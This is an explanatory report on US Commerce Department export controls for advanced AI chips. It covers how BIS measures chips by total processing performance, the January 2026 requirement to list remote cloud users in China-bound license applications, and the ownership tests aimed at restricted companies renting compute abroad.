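# Disclosure of Remote Users in AI Chip Export License Applications, and Its Effect on Cloud Access by Restricted Companies

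## AI chips, rented computing and export licenses

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the restrictions and grants licenses to export restricted goods. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) specify which goods need a license, and for which destinations, users and uses.

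A company that cannot buy AI chips can often rent them over the internet from a data center operator that acquired them lawfully, perhaps in a third country. Since January 2026, companies applying to send certain chips to China have had to tell BIS which customers from China and some other countries will use them remotely. Since November 2026, BIS has also required licenses for chips in data centers anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing to such customers. Both rules amend an older system designed for physical goods.

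### Why the chips matter

An AI model is a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through it while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that producing an advanced model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips several months or more. Model designs and supporting code are often public, or a competent rival can work them out. Computing power is scarcer, and it depends on physical chips, which a government can stop at a border.

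BIS imposed its first controls on these chips in October 2022. It said it feared that China's military and intelligence services would use AI to make decisions faster, run autonomous military systems, design and test weapons, and monitor Chinese citizens. BIS considered even small quantities of chips dangerous for those purposes. By 2025 it was also concerned about clusters of chips large enough to train the most advanced models. That concern depends on the premise that more computing produces a more capable model. BIS treats training computation as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, but has kept the option of adopting a better measure.

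### Renting instead of owning

Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS) means renting out computing hardware over a network. The provider buys servers full of AI chips, installs them in a data center and handles the power, cooling and repairs. A customer reserves chips for an hour or a year, uploads its own code and data, runs the job and downloads the results, while the servers stay in the data center. A chatbot customer, by contrast, gets answers from another company's model and has little control over what the chips compute.

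For most purposes, renting AI chips is as useful as owning them, because the customer can run computations on them and receive the results over a network. A customer that trains a model on rented chips can copy the model's weights to its own machines and keep them after the rental ends. The main disadvantage of renting is less secure supply, since the provider can cut off access. The renter also pays the provider's margin and cannot resell the chips or take them apart.

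There can also be several companies between the buyer of the chips and the user. BIS pointed out that one company may own the data center, another guard it, another own the chips, another handle network security and another use the computing. A regulator who knows where the chips went may therefore know little about who uses them.

### Shipments and the parties to them

Under the EAR, an export of physical goods is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, even if the goods don't move. For example, shipping servers from California to a data center in Malaysia is an export. Shipping them there from a factory in Taiwan is a reexport, and if the Malaysian owner later sells them to another company in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer.

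Factories in Taiwan make the chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer, sells. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover many foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. Without this rule, the controls would not cover most of the chips they are meant to restrict.

Whether a shipment is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer can decide a license application. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy toward some sales to China, but only for exports from the United States. Reexports and in-country transfers of the same chips remained under the stricter policy. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States to qualify, and an independent laboratory must test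 samples there before the shipment leaves.

The applicant is the company asking for the export license, usually the seller of the chips or of the servers that contain them. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and the end user is the party abroad that uses them. For a machine tool, the consignee and the end user are generally the same factory. These categories fit rented chips poorly, because the data center operator receives and keeps the chips, and in that sense uses them, while the companies whose programs run on them never receive them. BIS calls these companies remote end users, and the January 2026 rule required the applicant to list some of them.

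### How BIS decides

BIS reviews applications with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The EAR assign each kind of application a review policy, which officials use as a starting point. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant shows why its case is exceptional, which is possible at least in principle. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and weigh the particular buyer, goods and safeguards, but they can still refuse.

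When BIS moved one class of chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it estimated that it would receive about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. The change covers Nvidia's H200, a data center chip, and other chips of similar or lower performance, for end users in China or Macau, if the applicant supplies a set of certifications.

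The presumption of denial remains for most other sales of controlled chips to restricted destinations. The EAR define those destinations mainly by reference to Country Group D:5. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the group as the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for export control purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately. Since October 2023, a firm has also needed a license for controlled chips wherever it takes delivery if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. "Restricted company" here means any such firm, whether or not the US government has blacklisted it by name.

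### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need a license, BIS needs a measure of performance that works across designs. It uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of an AI chip's work. Manufacturers by convention count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The formula includes it because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so counting operations alone would overstate the performance of chips that use them. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

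Since manufacturers' data sheets normally include the factor of two already, the quick method is to multiply the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

At 16 bits the chip runs about half as fast, so the TPP is the same. The correct speed to use is the one for "dense" calculations. Data sheets often quote another for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, and for the H200 that figure is twice as high. Using it by mistake would give a TPP of more than 31,000 and put the chip in a different regulatory class.

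BIS rewrote its chip controls around TPP in October 2023. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, the revised control covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so a smaller chip of equally advanced design is not exempt merely because of its size. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold but well below the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review in the January 2026 rule.

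TPP does not measure how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits the chip's performance in practice. That is presumably why BIS set a second ceiling in January 2026, of 6,500 gigabytes per second between the chip and its memory. TPP can be added up across chips, so a thousand H200s have a total TPP of about 15.8 million. BIS has used such totals to set limits for entire data centers and countries.

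### Controls on the hardware, not its use

These licensing rules all apply to the movement or transfer of an item. Long before AI chips became a concern, BIS answered the separate question of whether selling time on a computer counts as an export.

In an advisory opinion of January 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) answered a company's questions about grid and cloud computing. BIS held that providing computing capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." A provider therefore does not have to ask its customers' nationality. The provider also does not become the exporter of data that a customer produces on the machines and sends abroad, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending it.

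The opinion had limits. If the provider sends the customer controlled software, or non-public technical instructions for using the service, that is still an export. Separate rules forbid Americans to provide even an uncontrolled service without a license if they know it will directly help with certain missile programs, or with chemical or biological weapons. The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so these rules can apply to a provider that isn't certain. BIS also limited its answers to the facts in the request, including that the provider could not see what its customers were running.

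BIS addressed remote users in one of its less noticed answers. A license exception then in force let companies ship certain computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, in person or over a network. BIS held that such a condition still applies to the hardware when its owner uses it to provide a service outside the EAR. For practical reasons, it then waived the condition for clouds in which a customer uses many machines at once and no one can tell which. BIS could still restrict remote use as a term of licensing the machine, even though it could not license the service itself. The January 2026 rule works in much the same way.

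The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is narrower than later citations sometimes suggest. It concerned customers who run an application on a provider's server without downloading it. Consistent with its 2009 opinion, BIS held that this involves no export of software, because the user sends data in and gets processed data back. Foreign government users could therefore run certain restricted encryption software on a server in the United States without a license. BIS added that there might still be an export of technology. The opinion did not mention specialized chips.

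DeButts (2014), a lawyer, counted the 2014 opinion as the third in a series. The second, from January 2011, concerned foreign IT staff who might see controlled technology that customers had stored in the cloud. BIS reasoned that the cloud provider was not an exporter and so could not be responsible for a "deemed export," the EAR's term for releasing controlled technology to a foreign national. Export Law Blog objected that a person can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the usual sense. The objection has some merit, but it did not change the 2009 position on computing capacity. BSA (2023), the software industry's trade association, still relied on that position in its comments to BIS on the October 2023 chip rule, citing the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

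By then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy advanced chips, but a Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent did not. That operator could rent the chips to the subsidiary, or to the parent in Beijing, as long as it had no reason to know of a forbidden use such as weapons work. The law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) likewise interprets the export controls in force before November 2026 as not barring data centers from giving remote access to places where shipping the chips would have required a license.

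BIS had already begun to address the gap in May 2025, when it issued guidance on the use of US chips to train Chinese AI models. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) warned that the guidance could itself give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a license requirement. How wide the gap was is still disputed, and Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's November 2026 statements about the legality of past arrangements "contestable." Even the November rule leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place, because the rule applies to the export or transfer of chips for a certain use and does not turn every sale of computing into an export.

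### The AI Diffusion Rule and the steps since 2022

The most ambitious attempt to control where AI computing goes was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a license for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. Companies from 18 allied destinations and the United States could generally have bought without one in those places, after certifying among other things that they would not rent out enough computing to train a top-end model to companies from elsewhere. D:5 countries and Macau would have stayed under the existing strict rules. Most other countries would have had a default allocation for ordinary licenses of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s, with separate allowances for small orders and for data centers that BIS had vetted. The rule would also have controlled the weights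 of the most advanced unpublished models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before that date, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The text nevertheless stayed on the books for another eighteen months. BIS formally rescinded it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, though it kept a few pieces, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. (The November rule writes "SI," for "Super Intelligence," where earlier rules have "AI," because an executive order changed the government's term.)

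The main steps ran as follows.

- October 7, 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security releases its first controls on advanced AI chips, aimed at China.
- October 25, 2023: BIS publishes *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with TPP thresholds, more countries and a headquarters test.
- April 4, 2024: BIS publishes clarifications to the chip controls.
- October 2, 2024: BIS creates a streamlined authorization for vetted data centers abroad.
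- December 2, 2024: New controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use take effect.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 16, 2025: BIS publishes *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), for chip factories and packagers.
- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and issues guidance on Chinese AI training.
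- December 8, 2025: President Trump announces H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class exports to China and Macau, and requires a list of certain remote users.
- November 19, 2026: The November 2026 rule takes effect, with a license requirement tied to remote access and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

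## Which remote users an applicant must name

The January 2026 rule sets nine conditions for case-by-case review, one of which is a list of remote end users. A seller of H200s can apply without the list, but BIS will then start from a presumption of denial, so in practice anyone who wants to sell these chips to China has to find out who will rent them.

### Which exports qualify

Case-by-case review covers exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD advertises about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second for the MI325X:

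TPP = 2,615 × 8 ≈ 20,920

The MI325X's memory bandwidth is about 6,000 GB/s. Both figures are a little under the ceilings, so BIS probably chose the ceilings to fit this chip. The H200 is further below both, with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both. The bandwidth figure includes separate memory chips as well as memory inside the processor's package, so a manufacturer can't get under the ceiling by moving memory out of the package.

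The buyer's location matters as much as the chip. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. When an application fits more than one review policy, a clumsily worded tie-breaker from BIS says "this licensing policy" applies, by which BIS must have meant the new case-by-case policy. Nearly every buyer in China is also headquartered there, so under the opposite reading the case-by-case policy would cover almost nothing.

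To get case-by-case review, the applicant must:

- report how many units of the chip have gone to US customers for use in the United States, along with its technical specifications;
- show that the exports will not delay US customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- show that exports to China and Macau stay within half of US shipments, measured in TPP;
- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them;
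- submit a description of the ultimate consignee's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures;
- list the intended remote end users from eight destinations;
- verify certain commitments by any consignee or end user that rents the chips out, including one about model weights;
- describe the consignee's physical security;
- confirm that an independent US laboratory will test every shipment, and name the laboratory.

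The limit of half of US shipments is cumulative, from the chip's US launch to the date of the application. Every unit of a given chip has the same TPP, so exports to China are limited to one chip for every two that US customers have received. If US customers have received 300,000 H200s, the limit is 150,000. A chip sold only in China cannot qualify, because its limit is zero.

It is less clear whose exports count toward the limit. In the rule's explanatory preamble, BIS referred to all shipments of the product to China and Macau. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applies the limit to the chips "to be exported." If that meant only the chips in one application, several server makers could each export up to the full limit. BIS's version makes more sense because the agency wanted to keep China's supply below that of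 the United States.

The summary in the preamble limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The regulation has no such cutoff date, so it is unclear whether a chip launched in, say, June 2026 could qualify if it met both ceilings and had enough US sales.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the new policy was accompanied by a US tariff increase on chips covered by the same performance thresholds. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States to qualify, so the tariff is presumably a way to collect the 25% fee that President Trump announced in December 2025.

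An applicant may submit the list after it applies. The list is part of the certification, and an application qualifies for case-by-case review if it includes either the certification or "a commitment to submit the certificate prior to export." Read literally, this would let BIS approve a license before seeing any names. However, BIS also wrote that it and the other agencies would base their decisions on information from the application process, and officials can wait for the list before deciding.

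BIS seems to have expected the list to take little work. It estimated that the new policy would add 28.3 hours of paperwork a year across about 100 additional applications, or 17 minutes each. That would barely be enough time to ask one data center operator for its customers' names, and not enough to check who owns those customers.

### The wording of the requirement

Paragraph (dd)(1)(vi) of supplement no. 2 to part 748 of the EAR requires the applicant to name every "intended" remote end user that would rent the chips in the application through IaaS and has one of three connections to any of eight destinations. The applicant must get this information from the ultimate consignee or another transaction party that has it.

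BIS did not specify whose intention counts. The applicant usually sells chips or servers and has no plans about who will rent them, so the consignee's intention presumably counts. It is also unclear how firm a plan has to be. Intended users surely include customers with signed contracts but not companies that might answer an advertisement next year. It is harder to classify customers who are still negotiating a price, or who rent older chips from the same operator and will probably move to the new ones. A cautious operator would name them all, but one that preferred a short list could put off signing contracts until it had the license.

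The list covers only users of the chips in that application. Suppose an operator has 10,000 older chips and is buying 2,000 H200s. If it keeps the H200s in a separate cluster, it needs to name only the customers who will use that cluster. If its software sends each job to whichever machine is free, any customer's job might run on an H200, so the operator would have to name every customer with a connection to the eight destinations. BIS waived its condition on remote users for such clouds in 2009, but the January 2026 rule has no similar waiver.

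The eight destinations are China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. BIS did not explain the choice. All but Macau are in Country Group D:5, which also includes countries not among the eight, such as Myanmar and Sudan. A Sudanese company's subsidiary in Dubai would need a license to buy an H200, but if it rented one in Shenzhen instead, the applicant would not have to name the subsidiary as a remote user.

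The two sets of countries can also become more different. When BIS removed Cambodia from Country Group D:5, it explained in the Federal Register that the State Department's list of arms embargoes controls whenever it differs from D:5. A State Department decision can therefore subject a country to the D:5 restrictions or free it from them, while the eight names stay the same until BIS amends the paragraph. The practical difference is probably small for now, since China has far more potential customers than all the omitted countries combined.

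An applicant must list a remote end user that is located in one of the eight destinations, has its headquarters there, or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. The rule's wording is ungrammatical, but any one of these connections seems to be enough. BIS mentioned only location and the parent's headquarters in the preamble. The location test makes the list broader than the category of restricted companies, which depends on headquarters alone. For example, an American bank's subsidiary in Beijing is not a restricted company, but the applicant must list it if it intends to rent the chips, because it is located in China.

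The applicant may be several contracts away from the people it has to name. A typical chain might run from an American server maker to a distributor, then to a data center operator in Shanghai and the operator's customers. BIS therefore required the applicant to get the names from whichever party to the transaction knows them. It did not require the remote users to sign anything. The EAR are stricter about some older sales of high-performance computers, for which the end user must sign a security safeguard plan that is submitted with the application.

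BIS also set no format for the list. It did not require the applicant to give addresses, owners, contract lengths, the number of chips each customer will use or what each customer will do with them. A list of company names alone would seem to satisfy the paragraph. BIS does get some related information elsewhere in the application, because applications for advanced AI chips must include a purchase order and the total TPP of each item, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation from August 2026.

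The paragraph does not require an applicant to state how many chips each customer will use, though officials can ask for this breakdown during their review. If an operator orders 2,000 H200s and names 40 customers, BIS knows that the chips have a total TPP of about 31.7 million, but not whether each customer will use 50 chips or one will use 1,900 and the others will share the rest. The difference matters a great deal if the worry is that someone will train an advanced model.

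### Training, running a model and querying one

BIS did not define "remote end user" in the January rule. The EAR's ordinary definition of an end user is little help, because it describes someone who receives the goods. BIS did not define IaaS either. The EAR usually put single quotation marks around a term with a special definition nearby. BIS opened such a quotation mark before "Infrastructure-as-a-Service" in this paragraph of the rule but never closed it. The notes that follow define only two technical measures of a chip. Perhaps BIS dropped a definition during drafting.

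The preamble is more useful. BIS wrote there that the receiving facility must manage and limit IaaS "including AI model training and inference." Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer questions or write code. A company that rents chips only for inference is therefore using IaaS, just like one that trains models, so an operator can't leave it off the list.

Much of the value of AI chips comes from inference. A company with a good model still needs large numbers of chips to serve it to customers or run many copies of it as software agents.

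The parenthesis does not settle whether someone who only queries a hosted model is a remote end user. A Chinese start-up that rented 500 H200s to run a chatbot with two million users would plainly be one, since it would choose the software, load the model and control the machines. The chatbot's users would also cause the chips to do inference, but they would only type questions and read the answers, and it would be strange to call them infrastructure customers.

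BIS probably did not want applicants to name chatbot users. Executive Order 13984, which dealt with foreign customers of US cloud providers in January 2021, described IaaS as a service on which customers can run software of their own choosing, which a chatbot's users can't do. BIS also set a separate condition that the operator must not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. If querying a model already counted as remote access to the hardware, much of that condition would be unnecessary, though it would still cover models trained on H200s and then run on other hardware. Finally, a list of two million chatbot users would be useless to the officials reviewing it, and the operator could not compile it before opening the service.

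Some services fall between renting machines and querying a model. A customer might upload its own data and have the provider adjust an existing model to it. The customer would be using the chips for training without choosing the software or seeing the servers. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* used broader wording, warning providers about "IaaS products or services, or other computing products or services" that assist in training certain models. The January 2026 paragraph has only the first half of that phrase. An operator could therefore argue that a managed training service is not IaaS and that its customers do not belong on the list. BIS could reply that it expressly included training. The preamble supports BIS's reading, but the omission makes the operator's argument plausible.

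The ultimate consignee is usually easier to tell apart from a remote end user because it takes delivery of the hardware. A large Chinese internet company that buys H200s for its own research is both the consignee and the end user. Its engineers may use the chips over a network from another city, but the company isn't renting them from anyone, so it has no IaaS customer to list. BIS would still know the company's name from the rest of the application. It is less clear whether an applicant must list a sister company in the same corporate group that uses the chips and pays an internal fee. The sister company is a separate legal person and arguably a customer, but BIS did not address rentals within a group.

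### Some harder cases

An applicant must name a Shanghai start-up that has already agreed to rent H200s in a Chinese data center, because the start-up is located and headquartered in China.

The requirement is less clear for an American company's Shanghai office. If the office is a Chinese subsidiary that rents the chips in its own name, it is located in China and belongs on the list. But the parent might sign the contract in California and give its Shanghai engineers passwords. The customer would then be an American company with an American parent, but the people running the jobs would be in China. BIS did not specify whether "located in" refers to the company that signs the contract or the people who use the machines. Naming the office would be safer, because the list is meant to identify who will use the chips. If only engineers in California used the account, the applicant would apparently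 not have to name anyone, even though the chips were in China.

Resellers raise a more serious problem. Suppose a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent rents 1,000 H200s from an operator in Beijing and sublets them to 30 Chinese start-ups. If the reseller is the remote end user, the applicant has no one to name, because Singapore is not one of the eight destinations. If the start-ups are the remote end users, the applicant must name all 30. The second reading fits the word "end" better, since the start-ups use the chips, and it also fits the aim of keeping prohibited parties off them.

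But the operator may know only the reseller, and the reseller may not be a party to the export. BIS required applicants to obtain the names from a party to the transaction that knows them, but did not explain what happens if no party does. It apparently expected such chains, because a neighboring condition applies to an "end user" that itself provides IaaS, but it did not specify how far down the chain the list must go. An official could refuse the license until the operator supplied the start-ups' names, or could accept the reseller's name alone.

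Customers who sign up after BIS issues the license are probably the biggest practical gap. They were not "intended" users when the applicant filed, and the paragraph does not require the applicant to update the list. Because H200s may stay in service for years and cloud customers can come and go within weeks, a list that was accurate when filed could be badly out of date a few months later.

Other provisions reduce this gap somewhat. Section 764.2(g) of the EAR treats statements to BIS as continuing, and requires whoever made them to report a change of material fact or intention on learning of it. An applicant that heard about an important new customer might therefore have to tell BIS. But a chip seller may never hear about its buyer's new customers, and one more start-up among 50 may not be a material change. BIS can also write a reporting requirement into an individual license. The operator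 must not transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user that the license does not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it. A customer that signed up after the application could apparently train a model on the chips but then have trouble getting the weights from the operator.

An applicant does not have to name a Chinese citizen living in Canada who rents a few H200s for a personal project. That person is not in any of the eight destinations and has no corporate headquarters or parent. Citizenship makes no difference here, unlike in the license exception that BIS discussed in 2009. The applicant would have to name the same person if they lived in Shanghai. If the person works in Toronto for a Chinese company's Canadian subsidiary and rents the chips for work, the subsidiary is the user, and the applicant must name it because of its parent.

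The wording does not settle what happens if the person rents from Canada and then spends six months in Shanghai. "Located in" could mean where a customer lives, where it registered its account or where it logs in. An operator can find a customer's billing address fairly easily, but tracking every customer's location at all times is much harder.

### Named users can still get access

Appearing on the list does not bar a company from using the chips. A separate condition requires the applicant to confirm that no prohibited party will get remote access, and most Chinese companies are not prohibited parties. BIS can approve an application that names a Shanghai start-up if the start-up is not on the Entity List, has no military role and is not otherwise subject to a ban.

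Disclosure also does not make an otherwise forbidden user acceptable. An applicant that accurately named a company on the Entity List as a remote user would show that its application failed another condition.

BIS can compare the names with its blacklists, ask intelligence agencies about companies it does not recognize, or find that one customer is renting chips from many operators. It can then approve the license, refuse it or approve it with restrictions. But the rule sets no standard for how a lawful but worrying customer should affect the decision. For example, an applicant would have to name a start-up that has no known military ties but is about to train one of China's most capable models, and officials would have to decide for themselves whether that customer is a reason to refuse the license.

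The names are also less useful because the chips are going to China. Most customers of a Chinese data center will be in China, so the applicant will have to name nearly all of them. The list may help BIS find a prohibited party, but a company's presence on it reveals very little about whether the company is dangerous. For a data center in Singapore, by contrast, a short list of Chinese customers would identify the ones BIS cares about most.

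### Rentals in other countries

The January list requirement does not apply to a data center in Singapore, because the rule's case-by-case policy covers only exports for end users in China or Macau. Under that rule, an applicant might have to name a Beijing start-up that rents H200s in Shenzhen, but not one that rents them from a Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent. The Malaysian operator could also offer chips above the January ceilings, which would make it more attractive to a company training a large model.

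The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated this as a separate problem ten months later. In its press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency described the aim as preventing companies from getting around its restrictions through "data centers in third countries." It pursued this aim mainly with the new license requirement for data centers, rather than by extending the January list to the rest of the world.

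The list changed little, if at all, during 2026. On May 31, BIS issued guidance confirming that companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau need licenses for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the guidance responded to confusion about the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance concerned who needs a license to receive chips, not whose names go on the list. In late August, CustomsMobile's copy of the paragraph still had the January wording, including the stray quotation mark.

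The November 2026 rule amended part 748, the part of the EAR that contains the paragraph, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned no change to the remote end user list in its summary of the rule. BIS also had to remove leftovers of the AI Diffusion Rule from part 748, such as instructions about national TPP allocations, when it formally rescinded that rule. The amendment is therefore weak evidence that BIS changed the list, but an applicant filing after November 19 should check the current wording before relying on the January text.

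## When a parent company brings a user into scope

If two companies in Singapore plan to rent H200s in the same Shanghai data center, and only one has an ultimate parent headquartered in Beijing, the applicant has to name only that one. BIS took this ownership test from its older controls on buying chips. The test has greater consequences there, because restricted companies have needed a license since November 2023 to receive advanced AI chips anywhere outside the United States. In November 2026, BIS used the same test to decide which cloud customers count toward the new license requirement for data centers.

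### Why BIS looked beyond location

The first chip controls, in October 2022, depended on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could get around them without smuggling. Its subsidiary could open a data center in Malaysia, buy American chips there and let engineers in Beijing use them over a network.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the ownership test a year later, in its October 2023 rule, to block that route. BIS explained that it wanted to stop companies from restricted countries "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training AI models. It gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China but located elsewhere. From the start, the test was therefore a response to remote access, although it controlled only who received the hardware.

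The test's effect depended on the destination. For some countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, the 2023 rule required a license for every buyer. BIS would presume approval for a local company there but denial for a Chinese group's local subsidiary. In Malaysia, a local company did not need a license, but a Chinese group's subsidiary did.

The rule applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" at the time of shipment that the chips were destined for a restricted company. If a Chinese group bought a Malaysian operator a year after its chips arrived, the original sale would still have been lawful, and it isn't obvious that selling shares in a company counts as transferring its chips. For chips made abroad, BIS clarified that a restricted company could trigger the rules as a purchaser, an intermediate or ultimate consignee, or an end user, but did not mention customers who only rent time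 on the chips.

The United States itself is also a large exception to the worldwide controls. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explain that the controls do not cover shipments into the country because these are neither exports nor reexports. A Chinese group's subsidiary in California could therefore buy H200s for a data center there without an export license, but its sister company in Malaysia would need one.

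### The May 2026 guidance

By early 2026, some exporters were unsure whether BIS still enforced the 2023 requirement because of how BIS had drafted the AI Diffusion Rule. The EAR divide advanced AI chips into a more powerful ".a" class, which includes the H200, and a less powerful ".b" class. The 2023 requirement covered both. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for ".a" chips to another section of the EAR, as part of the new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter selling H200s to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary could then argue that the only paragraph requiring a license was one that BIS had said it would not enforce.

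This argument was weak. BIS had not moved the requirement for ".b" chips, so the subsidiary would have needed a license for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. The paragraph also remained law, so at best the seller was relying on officials not to act on it.

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) discuss the decision in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. They expected it to have little practical effect, because the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything, but thought it added to the confusion.

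BIS responded on Sunday, May 31, with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that restricted companies' subsidiaries anywhere outside the United States still needed licenses. BIS reasoned that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's new requirements had not affected it. That decision applied only to chips for other companies.

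The guidance also covered chips that were already installed. "Bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise follow the EAR do not, "until further notice," have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of the guidance. This wording probably reflects the EAR's General Prohibition Ten, which forbids people to use, store or service goods they know were exported illegally. Without this concession, an operator that learned in June 2026 that its supplier should have had a license might have had to switch its chips off.

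Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide." A local operator misled by its distributor would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary would, since it knew who its parent was and had only interpreted the law in its own favor. The concession also does not cover new purchases or excuse past sales. BIS referred exporters to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, and a legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026) interprets this referral as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

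The number of chips that Chinese companies bought in this way is uncertain. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report about purchases by subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, including purchases of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200. An anonymous person in the chip supply chain told Reuters that the total was in the hundreds of thousands. Even 200,000 H200s would be about four times the default allocation that most countries would each have had through 2027 under the AI Diffusion Rule. But the estimate comes from only one person, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

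An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. This makes large unlicensed sales by Nvidia itself less likely. But server makers and distributors also sell Nvidia's chips, and they may not have received similar letters.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the guidance left another problem unsolved. According to Tolomia, he said that chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC no longer had to apply heightened scrutiny to check that their advanced chips were not destined for Chinese shell companies. Without such checks, a seller may not learn who a buyer's parent is, which makes the parent test much less useful.

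### What counts as a headquarters or a parent

In 2023, BIS did not define the test's two important terms, "headquartered" and "ultimate parent." Skadden's *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023) pointed out the missing definition of "ultimate parent." BIS evidently knew the test might cause trouble, because it asked the public how to define it and whether exporters could get the information needed to apply it.

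BIS used the phrase in the FAQs it issued that December but did not define it. In the FAQs' hypothetical cases, BIS simply stated where each company had its headquarters. One company was "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." or an allied country, so a company's presence in China does not by itself make it Chinese-headquartered. BIS used the phrase in its summary of the November 2026 rule, again without defining it.

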